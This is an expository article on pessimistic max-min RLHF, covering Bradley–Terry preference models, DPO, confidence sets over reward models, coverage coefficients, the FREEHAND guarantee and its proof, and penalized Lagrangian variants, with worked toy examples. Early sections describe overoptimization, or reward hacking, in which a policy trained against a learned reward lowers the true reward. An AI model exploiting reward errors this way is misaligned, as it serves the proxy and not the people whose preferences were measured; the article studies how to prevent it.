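# Which pessimism guarantees survive when max-min RLHF is made tractable

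## What problem does pessimism over a set of reward models solve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a language model to match people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns from those comparisons to give every response a score, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. In this setting, researchers call the language model a policy, written $\pi$, which is a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

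Max-min RLHF changes the last step because a finite set of comparisons fits many different reward models about equally well. The learner scores each policy by its lowest value under any reward model that fits, rather than by its value under the best-fitting one, and picks the policy with the highest score. This approach is called pessimism and comes from offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to choose actions well from a fixed record of earlier ones.

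### From comparisons to a policy

The raw material is offline preference data: $N$ comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, two responses and a label for the one that a person preferred. "Offline" means that the learner cannot ask for more labels. To turn labels into scores, most of this work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It posits a true reward $r^*$ and sets the probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ at

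$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0.5 give the higher-reward response a 62% chance of being preferred, and so do rewards of 101 and 100.5.

Maximum-likelihood fitting then searches a reward class, the set of reward functions the learner considers, for the function $\hat r$ that makes the observed labels most probable. It does this by minimizing the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over the data.

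The standard objective for the policy, in the form given by Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,a \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that change is penalized. The optimal policy has a closed form, with $\pi(a \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,a)/\beta)$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts this formula. It treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

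### Why the best estimate misleads

Both routes can make a model worse. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) recounts a finding by Gao and colleagues that the true reward first rises and then falls as training against a learned reward continues. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. A reward model may predict new comparisons of the same kind quite well and still be wrong about the responses that a changed policy starts to produce, because the data contain no evidence of what would have happened had the language model answered differently. Huang and colleagues point out that online methods, which collect fresh feedback during training, reduce the problem.

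The mechanism is easiest to see in a simpler setting than language models. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses a bandit, a set of options with unknown average payoffs. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that we estimate option A's payoff at 0.70 ± 0.05 from many samples and option B's at 0.75 ± 0.40 from a handful. A greedy learner picks B because its estimate is higher, even though its true payoff may be as low as 0.35. The problem gets worse with hundreds of rarely sampled options, because the highest estimate will probably belong to one whose payoff happens to be greatly overestimated.

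The remedy is to rank options by a lower bound. Write $R(a)$ for the true payoff of option $a$, $R^-(a)$ for a valid lower bound on it, $\hat a$ for the option with the highest lower bound and $a^*$ for the truly best option. Then

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*).$$

The first step holds because $R^-(\hat a)$ does not exceed $R(\hat a)$, and the second because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound. The right-hand side depends only on the uncertainty about the best option, not on errors about the other options, however large they are. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an online learner has reason to overrate uncertain actions instead, because it will then try them and collect the missing information. An offline learner cannot correct its estimates this way.

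Zhu and colleagues made the same point for preference data, using a problem with four actions and a linear reward. The greedy policy on the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 in expectation at every sample size above one, so more data of the same kind need not help. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the number $n$ of comparisons.

That result bears on a question Huang and colleagues raise. A data set with gaps may lack the information needed to avoid overoptimization, in which case no algorithm could help, or it may contain that information but the usual algorithms fail to use it well. Offline reinforcement learning theory suggests the second explanation, at least when the data contain enough information about some good policy.

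### Three responses and one comparison

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) gives a small example adapted from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024). The example has no prompt and three responses, with true rewards $r^*(a)=1$, $r^*(b)=0.5$ and $r^*(c)=0$. The data consist of a single comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. The reference policy gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

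Because the reference probabilities of $a$ and $b$ are equal, they cancel, and the DPO loss is

$$\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Any policy with $\pi(b)=0$ and $\pi(a)>0$ minimizes this loss. The probability taken from $b$ can go to $a$, $c$, or any mixture of the two without changing the loss. Liu and colleagues give the solution (0.5, 0, 0.5). Xu and colleagues had already given a more extreme one, (0.1, 0, 0.9).

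Let the reward class contain every assignment of numbers between 0 and 1 to the three responses. The best fit sets $r(a)=1$ and $r(b)=0$, with a loss of 0.313. The true reward fits slightly worse, with a loss of 0.474. To keep the true reward in its set, a pessimistic learner must therefore accept every reward whose log-likelihood is within about 0.161 of the best. Setting the slack at exactly that value, which is possible only in a toy example, leaves all rewards with $r(a) - r(b) \ge 0.5$. The reward of $c$ can be anything from 0 to 1.

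For a given policy, the worst of these reward models gives each action the lowest reward the data permit, so $r(a)=0.5$ and $r(b)=r(c)=0$. The policy's worst expected reward is therefore $0.5\,\pi(a)$, and maximizing it puts all the probability on $a$.

| Policy | $\pi(a)$ | $\pi(b)$ | $\pi(c)$ | Expected true reward | Worst consistent expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
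| DPO solution in Liu and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| DPO solution in Xu and colleagues | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Always $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both DPO solutions fit the comparison perfectly but are worse than the reference policy that training started from. In every row, the last column is a lower bound on the column before it. However, these bounds don't rank the policies correctly, because the first DPO solution has a slightly higher bound than the reference policy even though it is worse under the true rewards.

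In Xu and colleagues' version of the example, the KL term keeps the policy from choosing $c$, because their reference policy gives $c$ probability zero and exact KL-regularized training cannot raise a probability of zero. The protection is much weaker when the reference probability is 0.10. Suppose the fitted reward happens to set $\hat r(c)=1$, which does not lower the likelihood. At $\beta=0.1$, the closed-form optimum then raises the probability of $c$ from 0.10 to 0.18. Theorists disagree somewhat about how much the KL term helps. Zhu and colleagues read their analysis as a rationale for regularizing toward the original policy, whereas Huang and colleagues argue that KL regularization is provably too weak to prevent overoptimization. The toy example fits the second view better.

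Real reward models and policies share parameters across responses, so the training data influences what they assign to unseen responses, but this extrapolation can be wrong. Xu and colleagues trained small neural networks on a synthetic problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. In one case, DPO raised the probability of an uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23.

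### Why a baseline must be subtracted

The calculation above assumed that no reward falls below zero. Comparison data can't justify this assumption, because subtracting 100 from every reward lowers the value of every policy by 100 but doesn't change the likelihood of the data. If the reward class allows shifts of any size, the worst-case value of every policy is minus infinity, so it can't be used to choose among them.

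The way out is to measure only what comparisons can reveal. Fix a baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ and define the relative value of $\pi$ under a reward $r$ as

$$G_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi}[r(x,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r(x,a)].$$

A constant shift now cancels, and so does any shift that depends on the prompt alone.

Zhu and colleagues show the effect with two actions whose features (the numbers that a linear reward weights and sums) are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both actions have the same first coordinate, so comparing them cannot determine its weight, and the uncertainty about the first action's reward by itself can be arbitrarily large. Subtracting the second action's features as a baseline leaves only the difference (0, 1), which every comparison measures directly.

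Subtracting a baseline cannot change which policy is best under one fixed reward, but it can under a minimum over rewards, because a reward can lower $\pi$'s relative value by raising the baseline's value. In the three-response example, with $a$ as the baseline, the worst relative value is $-(1-\pi(a))$, and the learner again chooses $a$. With $c$ as the baseline, the worst consistent reward is $r(a)=0.5$, $r(b)=0$, $r(c)=1$, which gives $-0.5\,\pi(a)-\pi(b)$, and the best policy is to always answer $c$. This happens because the data contain nothing about $c$, so the learner cannot rule out that moving away from $c$ would lower the reward. Liu and colleagues therefore require a baseline that the data cover, and their experiments use the data set's preferred responses.

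### The max-min problem

Let $\ell(r)$ be the log-likelihood of the $N$ labels under reward $r$, let $\mathcal{R}$ be the reward class, and let $\zeta$ be the slack. The confidence set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}) = \{\, r \in \mathcal{R} : \ell(r) \ge \ell(\hat r) - \zeta \,\},$$

and the learned policy is

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})} \; G_r(\pi).$$

The method keeps every reward function that explains the labels nearly as well as the best one, scores each policy by its smallest advantage over the baseline under any of those functions, and chooses the policy with the highest score. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) stated the problem in this form and gave a guarantee for its exact solution. The slack $\zeta$, or confidence radius, has to be large enough to keep the true reward in the set,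 since otherwise the minimum is no longer a lower bound on the policy's true relative value. Increasing $\zeta$ further makes the bound looser. The similarly named method *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead maximizes the smallest utility across groups of people with different preferences.

### Covering one policy or all of them

How much the worst-case reward function can underrate a policy depends on coverage, meaning how well the data constrain that policy's value. A reward function that is nearly right about the differences between compared responses can still be wrong about a policy's relative value, and the single-policy concentrability $C$ is the largest factor by which the error can grow. If the typical (root-mean-square) error on the compared pairs is 0.1 and $C$ is 3 for a given policy, the reward function can underrate that policy's relative value by at most 0.3.

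Huang and colleagues use a cruder coefficient, the average of $\pi(a \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, which is easy to compute by hand when the compared responses come from the reference policy. It equals 1 for the reference policy itself. In the three-response example, it is $1/0.45 \approx 2.2$ for the policy that always answers $a$ and 10 for the policy that always answers $c$. If the reference probability of $c$ is instead 0.001, with the rest split evenly between $a$ and $b$, the two values become about 2 and 1,000.

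Guarantees for greedy learners generally depend on the largest coefficient over all policies, because the learner might choose any of them. A pessimistic learner's guarantee instead depends on the coefficient of the comparator, the policy we measure the result against. If the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the coefficient, the greedy guarantee in the last example requires about 500 times as much data as the pessimistic one, only because of a bad response.

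The gap can grow exponentially with response length. Jiang and Xie consider a tree in which each of $H$ successive choices has $A$ options and every path counts as a policy. The all-policy coefficient is then at least $A^H$ for any data distribution. Ten choices among four options give a coefficient of more than a million, and a language model makes hundreds of choices among tens of thousands of tokens.

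The bound holds for every comparator policy at once, not just the optimal one, and each comparator has its own coefficient, so none has to be chosen in advance. If the data cover the optimal policy badly, the bound against it is weak, but the same learned policy still competes with any other policy that the data cover well.

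## What does the exact method guarantee, and why can it not be run?

Zhan and colleagues call their algorithm for the max-min problem FREEHAND. It takes as input the comparisons, the slack $\zeta$, a baseline and a model of how each action changes the environment. For a language model the last input is trivial, because each action appends a token to the text. The algorithm fits $\hat r$, forms the confidence set $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})$ and returns the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest worst-case value $L(\pi) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})} G_r(\pi)$.

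The rewards score whole responses and need not break down into scores for single tokens. Each policy is evaluated under its own worst-case reward. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) calls this "policy-centric pessimism" and identifies it with robust optimization. In its example with two possible worlds, the rule accepts a negligible loss in one world to avoid a loss of 1 in the other.

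### The coverage coefficient and the theorem

Let $e_r = r^* - r$ be the error of a reward $r$. For a policy $\pi$, Zhan and colleagues define the single-policy concentrability as

$$C(\pi) = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e_r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[e_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(e_r(x,a) - e_r(x,a'))^2\big]}}\right\},$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the two responses in a compared pair. The numerator is the amount by which $r$ underrates the policy's relative value. The denominator is the root-mean-square error of $r$ on the reward differences that the data measure. Only underrating counts, since a reward that flatters the comparator does no harm in the proof below. For the baseline policy itself the numerator is zero, and so is $C$.

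The three-response example illustrates the size of $C$. Suppose both responses in every pair come from the reference policy (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), which also serves as the baseline, and the reward class allows any reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives $C(\pi) = \sqrt{(m-1)/2}$, where $m$ is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. This is 0.78 for the policy that always answers $a$ and 2.12 for the policy that always answers $c$. A smaller reward class can only lower these numbers, because the supremum runs over fewer errors.

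The main theorem fixes the slack at $\zeta = c_1 \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every comparator $\pi_c$ then satisfies

$$G_{r^*}(\pi_c) - G_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi_c)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c_2 \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The left-hand side is the difference in true expected reward, because the baseline's reward cancels. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ do not depend on the problem. The bracketing number $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the reward class by counting the pairs of lower and upper functions needed to sandwich every preference model in the class to within $1/N$. For a finite class, it is at most the number of rewards. For a linear reward with $d$ weights, its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

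The factor $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference curve. For the logistic curve and rewards between 0 and $R$, it equals $2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}$, which is about 5 at $R=1$, 150 at $R=5$ and 22,000 at $R=10$. The number of comparisons needed for a given gap grows with $C^2\kappa^2$, so raising $R$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the theoretical requirement by about 870. Zhan and colleagues point out that if every step can earn reward, $R$ grows with response length and $\kappa$ grows exponentially with it.

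### Why the theorem holds

The proof has five steps, and it pays to keep them apart because each relaxation damages different ones.

*The true reward lies in the set.* For a finite class of $M$ rewards, take the probability of the observed labels under a fixed candidate $r$, divided by their probability under $r^*$. People generate the labels according to $r^*$, so this ratio has expected value 1, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/M$. Summing over all $M$ candidates, the probability that any of them, $\hat r$ included, has a log-likelihood more than $\log(M/\delta)$ above that of $r^*$ is at most $\delta$. A slack of that size therefore keeps $r^*$ in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues apply the same argument to the upper functions of the brackets, which changes only the constants.

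*The worst-case value is at most the true value.* Since $r^*$ is one of the rewards in the minimum, $L(\pi) \le G_{r^*}(\pi)$. This holds for all policies simultaneously, including $\hat\pi$, even though the learner chose $\hat\pi$ using the same data.

*The chosen policy has the best worst case.* Hence $L(\hat\pi) \ge L(\pi_c)$, and

$$G_{r^*}(\pi_c) - G_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; G_{r^*}(\pi_c) - L(\hat\pi) \;\le\; G_{r^*}(\pi_c) - L(\pi_c).$$

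This is the bandit argument with policies in place of options. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) show in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* that it works for a confidence set of any shape, as long as the set contains the true reward. The remaining step is to bound how far the comparator's value under the worst reward in the set falls below its true value.

*Every reward in the set is nearly right on the data.* A reward that misjudges preference probabilities by a typical amount $p$ loses log-likelihood of order $p^2$ per comparison, or $Np^2$ in total. A reward in the set can lose at most $\zeta$ in total, so its $p$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\zeta/N}$. This gives the $1/\sqrt N$ rate, because $\zeta$ stays almost constant as $N$ grows. The full proof uses a lemma from earlier work to handle random fluctuations. An error in probability becomes an error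 in reward difference at most $\kappa$ times as large. At $R=5$, an error of 0.01 in probability can correspond to an error of about 0.9 in the reward difference where the curve is flattest. The bound with $\kappa$ is looser and allows 1.5.

*The coefficient bounds the error on the comparator.* By the definition of $C$, the worst reward underestimates the comparator $\pi_c$ by at most $C(\pi_c)$ times that reward's error on the compared pairs. Substituting the previous step's bound on that error gives the theorem.

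### The linear case

Zhu and colleagues had earlier solved a special case in which the inner minimum has a formula. Let $r_\theta(x,a) = \theta^\top \phi(x,a)$ for known features $\phi$, let $\hat\theta$ be the maximum-likelihood weights, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $zz^\top$ over the feature differences $z$ between compared responses. Their pessimistic maximum-likelihood method keeps all weights in an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$,

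$$(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda_0 I)(\theta - \hat\theta) \le f^2,$$

where $\lambda_0$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Write $v_\pi$ for the policy's average features minus those of the baseline. Minimizing $\theta^\top v_\pi$ over the ellipsoid gives

$$L(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top v_\pi - f\,\sqrt{v_\pi^\top(\Sigma+\lambda_0 I)^{-1}v_\pi}.$$

So the search for a worst reward reduces to subtracting a penalty, which is large when $v_\pi$ points in a direction that the comparisons rarely measure. Suppose that $\hat\theta = (0.5, 0.8)$, $f = 0.1$, $\lambda_0 = 0$, and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01. A policy with $v_\pi = (1,0)$ has an estimated relative value of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, which leaves 0.4. A policy with $v_\pi = (0,1)$ has a higher estimate of 0.8, but its penalty of 1 leaves $-0.2$, so the learner chooses the first policy.

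The two guarantees agree because of one inequality. For any weights $\theta$, the error in the comparator's relative value is $(\theta^*-\theta)^\top v_{\pi_c}$, and by Cauchy–Schwarz this is at most

$$\sqrt{v_{\pi_c}^\top \Sigma^{-1} v_{\pi_c}}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{(\theta^*-\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta^*-\theta)}.$$

The second factor is the root-mean-square error on the observed pairs, so the first factor is an upper bound on $C(\pi_c)$ if the denominator of $C$ averages over the observed pairs instead of their distribution. Zhan and colleagues note that their proof works with either average. In the numerical example, the first factor equals 1 for the first policy and 10 for the second. FREEHAND thus recovers the linear result up to logarithmic factors, although it builds its set directly from the likelihood instead of from an ellipsoid.

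*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) compares the greedy and pessimistic bounds for linear rewards. The greedy bound contains the error of $\hat\theta$ in every direction. The pessimistic bound contains only the ellipsoid's radius times the length of $v_{\pi_c}$ in the norm defined by the data, and it holds for any comparator and any baseline.

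Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on their rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case over linear problems with a given coverage. The ellipsoid may still not be the best set for an individual problem. Li and colleagues compare sets of different shapes for linear rewards that the learner observes directly. They find that the bound for a box-shaped set (in suitably rescaled coordinates) is at least as good as the ellipsoid's, up to logarithmic factors, and is better by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, or 10 for 100 features, when the comparator's rescaled features lie along one axis. "Exact" here means that the learner solves the max-min problem exactly, and a different confidence set may still give a better policy.

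### How much coverage any method needs

The theorem is of little use if $C$ is very large, so it matters whether a better method could work with less coverage. Zhan and colleagues give two lower bounds that involve ratios of the comparator's probabilities to the data's. The response-level ratio is the largest such ratio for any complete response, and the step-level ratio is the largest for any single action in a given state at a given step. If the baseline produced one side of the compared pairs, $C$ is at most the square root of the response-level ratio (taken against the distribution of the other side), and it is of that order when the reward class contains every function.

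A lower bound shows that dependence on the response-level ratio is unavoidable in this setting. Suppose a rare response makes up a fraction $1/K$ of the data, a common response makes up the rest, and the rare one is either slightly better or slightly worse. Only comparisons that include the rare response are informative, and there are on the order of $N/K$ of them, so no algorithm can detect reward differences smaller than about $\sqrt{K/N}$. FREEHAND's upper bound has the same dependence on $K$ and $N$.

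The other lower bound shows that a small step-level ratio is not enough. The construction amounts to a problem with two tokens, A and B, where the data contain only the responses AB and BA, in equal shares. In one world each A has a reward of 1 and each B has a reward of 0, and in the other world the rewards are swapped. Both observed responses have a total reward of 1 in either world, so the comparison labels are random and carry no information about the rewards. The best response is AA in one world and BB in the other. Any policy's losses in the two worlds add up to 2, so it loses at least 1 in one of them, even with infinitely many comparisons. Yet each token appears half the time in each position, so the step-level ratio is only 2.

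Later results qualify this. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) assumes that the reward is a sum over steps and that the data came from a single policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. Under these assumptions, the step-level ratio is sufficient for learning from total rewards, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps $H$, and the result extends to preferences. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) adds pessimism, so that only the comparator's ratio matters. The resulting gap is of order $H^2\sqrt{K_{\text{step}}/N}$, where $K_{\text{step}}$ is the comparator's step-level ratio, and preference labels change only the constants that depend on the preference model. The paper also proves that the factor $H^2$ is unavoidable when the labels are numerical scores of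 whole trajectories.

The two-token example does not contradict this, because its data could only come from a process whose second token depends on its first. If both positions share one state, a policy that picks A half the time in each position also produces AA and BB, each a quarter of the time, and comparisons with those responses settle the question.

The improvement does not carry over to language models when the state is defined, as it usually is, as the entire text so far. The state and action at the last step then determine the whole response, so the step-level ratio at that step equals the response-level ratio. A ratio of 2 for each token compounds to about $10^{30}$ over 100 tokens. The reward class can keep $C$ manageable. If rewards depend on a modest number of features, the data need to cover only the comparator's average features, not its exact responses.

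### Five separate promises

The theorem and its proof contain five promises that a practical method may keep or break separately.

| Promise | Exact form | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Valid lower bound | $L(\pi) \le G_{r^*}(\pi)$ for every policy | $r^*$ is in the confidence set |
| Error rate | The gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ | A nearly constant slack leaves only rewards with small error on the data |
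| Coverage | The gap is proportional to $C(\pi_c)$, for every comparator at once and without knowing $C$ | The learned policy has the best worst case |
| Safety relative to the baseline | $G_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \ge 0$ | The lower bound is valid and $L(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}) = 0$ |
| Setting known in advance | $\zeta$ depends only on the reward class, $N$ and $\delta$ | The likelihood-ratio argument |

Minimizing over a confidence set gives the coverage guarantee without requiring the learner to know $C(\pi)$, which appears only in the proof. The worst reward in the set for a poorly covered policy is automatically far below the truth, so the learner doesn't need to compute a separate penalty. Jiang and Xie analyze an alternative for general offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner computes each policy's value under the best-fitting reward and subtracts an error bound proportional to $C(\pi)$.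 This would give the same guarantee, but the learner would need to know $C(\pi)$ for every policy, and in general it cannot. For preference data, the definition of $C$ even involves the unknown $r^*$.

Safety relative to the baseline follows from validity. Under any reward, the baseline's advantage over itself is zero, so $L(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}) = 0$. The learned policy has the highest worst-case value, so $L(\hat\pi) \ge 0$, and validity then gives $G_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \ge 0$. This guarantee holds for any sample size because the learner can fall back on the baseline. However, a policy can satisfy it without improving on the baseline. In the three-response example with $c$ as the baseline, always answering $c$ meets the guarantee but gains nothing over it. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline that matches one side of the compared pairs. If the learner estimates that baseline's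 reward from the $N$ recorded responses, the guarantee weakens by a term of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/N}$.

Knowing how to set $\zeta$ in advance matters because an offline learner has no safe way to try several values and see which gives the best policy.

### What all five promises assume

Above all, $r^*$ must be in the reward class. Suppose people care about accuracy, the class can express only a preference for length, and longer answers in the data happen to be more accurate. A reward that fits worse than the best in the class by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ per comparison drops out of the set once $N$ exceeds roughly $\zeta/\varepsilon$, so more data shrink the set around a wrong reward, one that favors length. The "lower bound" on the value of a policy that rambles can then be far above its true value.

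The guarantee also assumes that the labels follow a known preference curve applied to differences in a single reward. This assumption fails if annotators want different things. The comparisons must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and rewards must have a known range. The set of policies must include the comparator and the baseline, and the learner must find the true optimum of both the minimization and the maximization.

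### Why nobody can run it on a large model

Zhan and colleagues say the max-min step is "computationally hard in general", but they give no formal hardness theorem. The max-min form alone does not make the problem hard. For a fixed reward, the relative value is linear in the probabilities that the policy gives to responses. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so the outer problem maximizes a concave function of those probabilities. If each response has its own free reward value, the log-likelihood is also concave in those values, so the confidence set is convex. An ordinary convex solver could solve the three-response example quickly.

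Neither advantage holds for a language model. With 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of length 100, too many to list their probabilities. The learner has to optimize the network's weights instead, and the objective is not concave in those weights. The reward model is also a neural network, and the weights that satisfy the likelihood constraint may form a nonconvex region or several separate ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore warn that their method may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network.

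Each policy has its own worst reward, so every policy update requires a new inner minimization, which amounts to training a reward model on the whole data set under a hard constraint. Ten thousand updates would require ten thousand such runs. Each run would also have to find the global minimum, since any other reward in the set gives only an upper bound on $L(\pi)$. Jiang and Xie describe the analogous method in general offline reinforcement learning as information-theoretic, meaning that it establishes what can be learned from the data but not how to compute it. They also present a related, efficient algorithm that assumes a subroutine for finding the worst-case function for any given policy. This subroutine is a convex program for linear function classes, but they consider it difficult to implement for deep networks.

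For practical use, Zhan and colleagues suggest moving the likelihood constraint into the objective as a penalty and alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward.

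## What is lost when the constraint becomes a penalty with a fixed weight?

The penalty that Zhan and colleagues suggest comes from a standard device in optimization, the Lagrangian. The exact method forbids rewards that fit the data badly. The Lagrangian version allows them but charges for the misfit at a price $\lambda$, so the inner search runs over the whole reward class:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\; G_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\ell(r).$$

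Without a hard constraint, each gradient step on the reward needs only a response from the current policy, a response from the baseline and one recorded comparison. Zhan and colleagues gave no guarantee for this version. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody knew how many comparisons it needs, and they prove a bound for a close variant,

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big\{\eta\,\big[G_r(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\mathcal L(r)\Big\},\qquad \mathcal L(r)=-\frac{\ell(r)}{N}.$$

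Here $\mathcal L$ is the average log-loss. If $\beta=0$, dividing this objective by $\eta$ gives the Lagrangian version with $\lambda = 1/(\eta N)$. A larger $\eta$ makes the learner more pessimistic, because a reward that fits poorly can still be the inner minimizer if it lowers the policy's value enough. As $\eta$ approaches zero, only the best-fitting rewards matter and the learner becomes greedy. The KL term is included mainly so that Liu and colleagues can rewrite the objective as DPO plus an imitation loss. The argument is simpler if we start with $\beta=0$.

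### Every weight gives a valid lower bound

Define the penalized value of a policy as

$$D_\eta(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{G_r(\pi)+\frac{\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L(\hat r)}{\eta}\Big\}.$$

Subtracting $\mathcal L(\hat r)$ shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice of policy. Now take the reward in the confidence set that attains the exact worst case $L(\pi)$. It is one of the candidates in this minimization, and its average loss exceeds the best by at most $\zeta/N$. Therefore

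$$D_\eta(\pi)-\frac{\zeta}{\eta N}\;\le\;L(\pi)\;\le\;G_{r^*}(\pi).$$

The first inequality follows from weak duality, and the second from the validity of the exact method. Both hold for every policy and every $\eta>0$, without assuming convexity, if the true reward is in the confidence set. The correction $\zeta/(\eta N)$ is the same for all policies, so the learner can pick a policy without knowing $\zeta$ and needs $\zeta$ only to report a numerical lower bound. The learner must still find the exact inner minimum.

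The three-response example shows how tight the bound is. It has a single comparison, a slack of 0.161 and rewards between 0 and 1, so no baseline is needed. For a policy that never answers $b$, the worst reward has $r(b)=r(c)=0$ and a value of $r(a)$ that balances lower policy value against higher log-loss.

| Policy | Exact worst case $L(\pi)$ | Bound with $\eta=0.38$ | Bound with $\eta=0.76$ |
|---|---|---|---|
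| Always $a$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Half $a$, half $c$ | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

For each policy, the penalized bound equals the exact one at some weight $\eta$, but that weight is twice as large for the second policy. The second policy gives answer $a$ half as often as the first, so lowering $r(a)$ reduces its value half as much, and $\eta$ must be doubled to bring $r(a)$ down to the same level of 0.5.

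When the reward class is not convex, the penalized bound can be lower than the exact one even with the best weight for the policy. Suppose the class has only three rewards. They give a policy relative values of 1, 0.6 and −1, and their excess losses are zero, half the slack and one and a half times the slack. The exact method discards the third reward and returns 0.6, while the best penalized bound over all $\eta$ is −0.33. The penalty cannot exclude the third reward, and a weight large enough to offset that reward's low value also increases the correction that the learner must subtract.

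### What a single weight does to poorly covered policies

With linear rewards, the effect of fixing the weight has a formula. Near its minimum the log-loss is close to a quadratic, so replace the fit term by $\frac{1}{2\tau}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\hat\theta)$, where $\tau$ is $\eta$ divided by the curvature of the loss. Let $m=\sqrt{v_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}v_\pi}$, the linear version of the coverage coefficient. The exact method and the penalized method then score a policy as

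$$\hat\theta^\top v_\pi - f\,m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat\theta^\top v_\pi-\frac{\tau}{2}\,m^2,$$

leaving out the constant correction in the second. The exact method subtracts an amount proportional to the uncertainty about the policy's value, and the fixed weight subtracts an amount proportional to its square. Including the correction, which is $f^2/(2\tau)$ here, the two scores agree only if $\tau=f/m$.

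A fixed weight can reduce true reward even when the estimates are perfect. Suppose a target policy's true reward is 0.5 above the baseline's, the estimate $\hat\theta$ is exactly right, $m=10$ and $f=0.01$. The exact method subtracts 0.1 and chooses the target. With $\tau=0.01$, the ideal value for a policy with $m=1$, the penalized method subtracts 0.5, so the target scores no higher than the baseline. A learner that can mix the two policies does somewhat better. Following the target with probability $p$ scores $0.5p-0.5p^2$, which is highest at $p=0.5$, so the learner gets 0.25 less true reward than with the exact method. In general, a fixed weight can lose $\tau m^2/4$ in this way.

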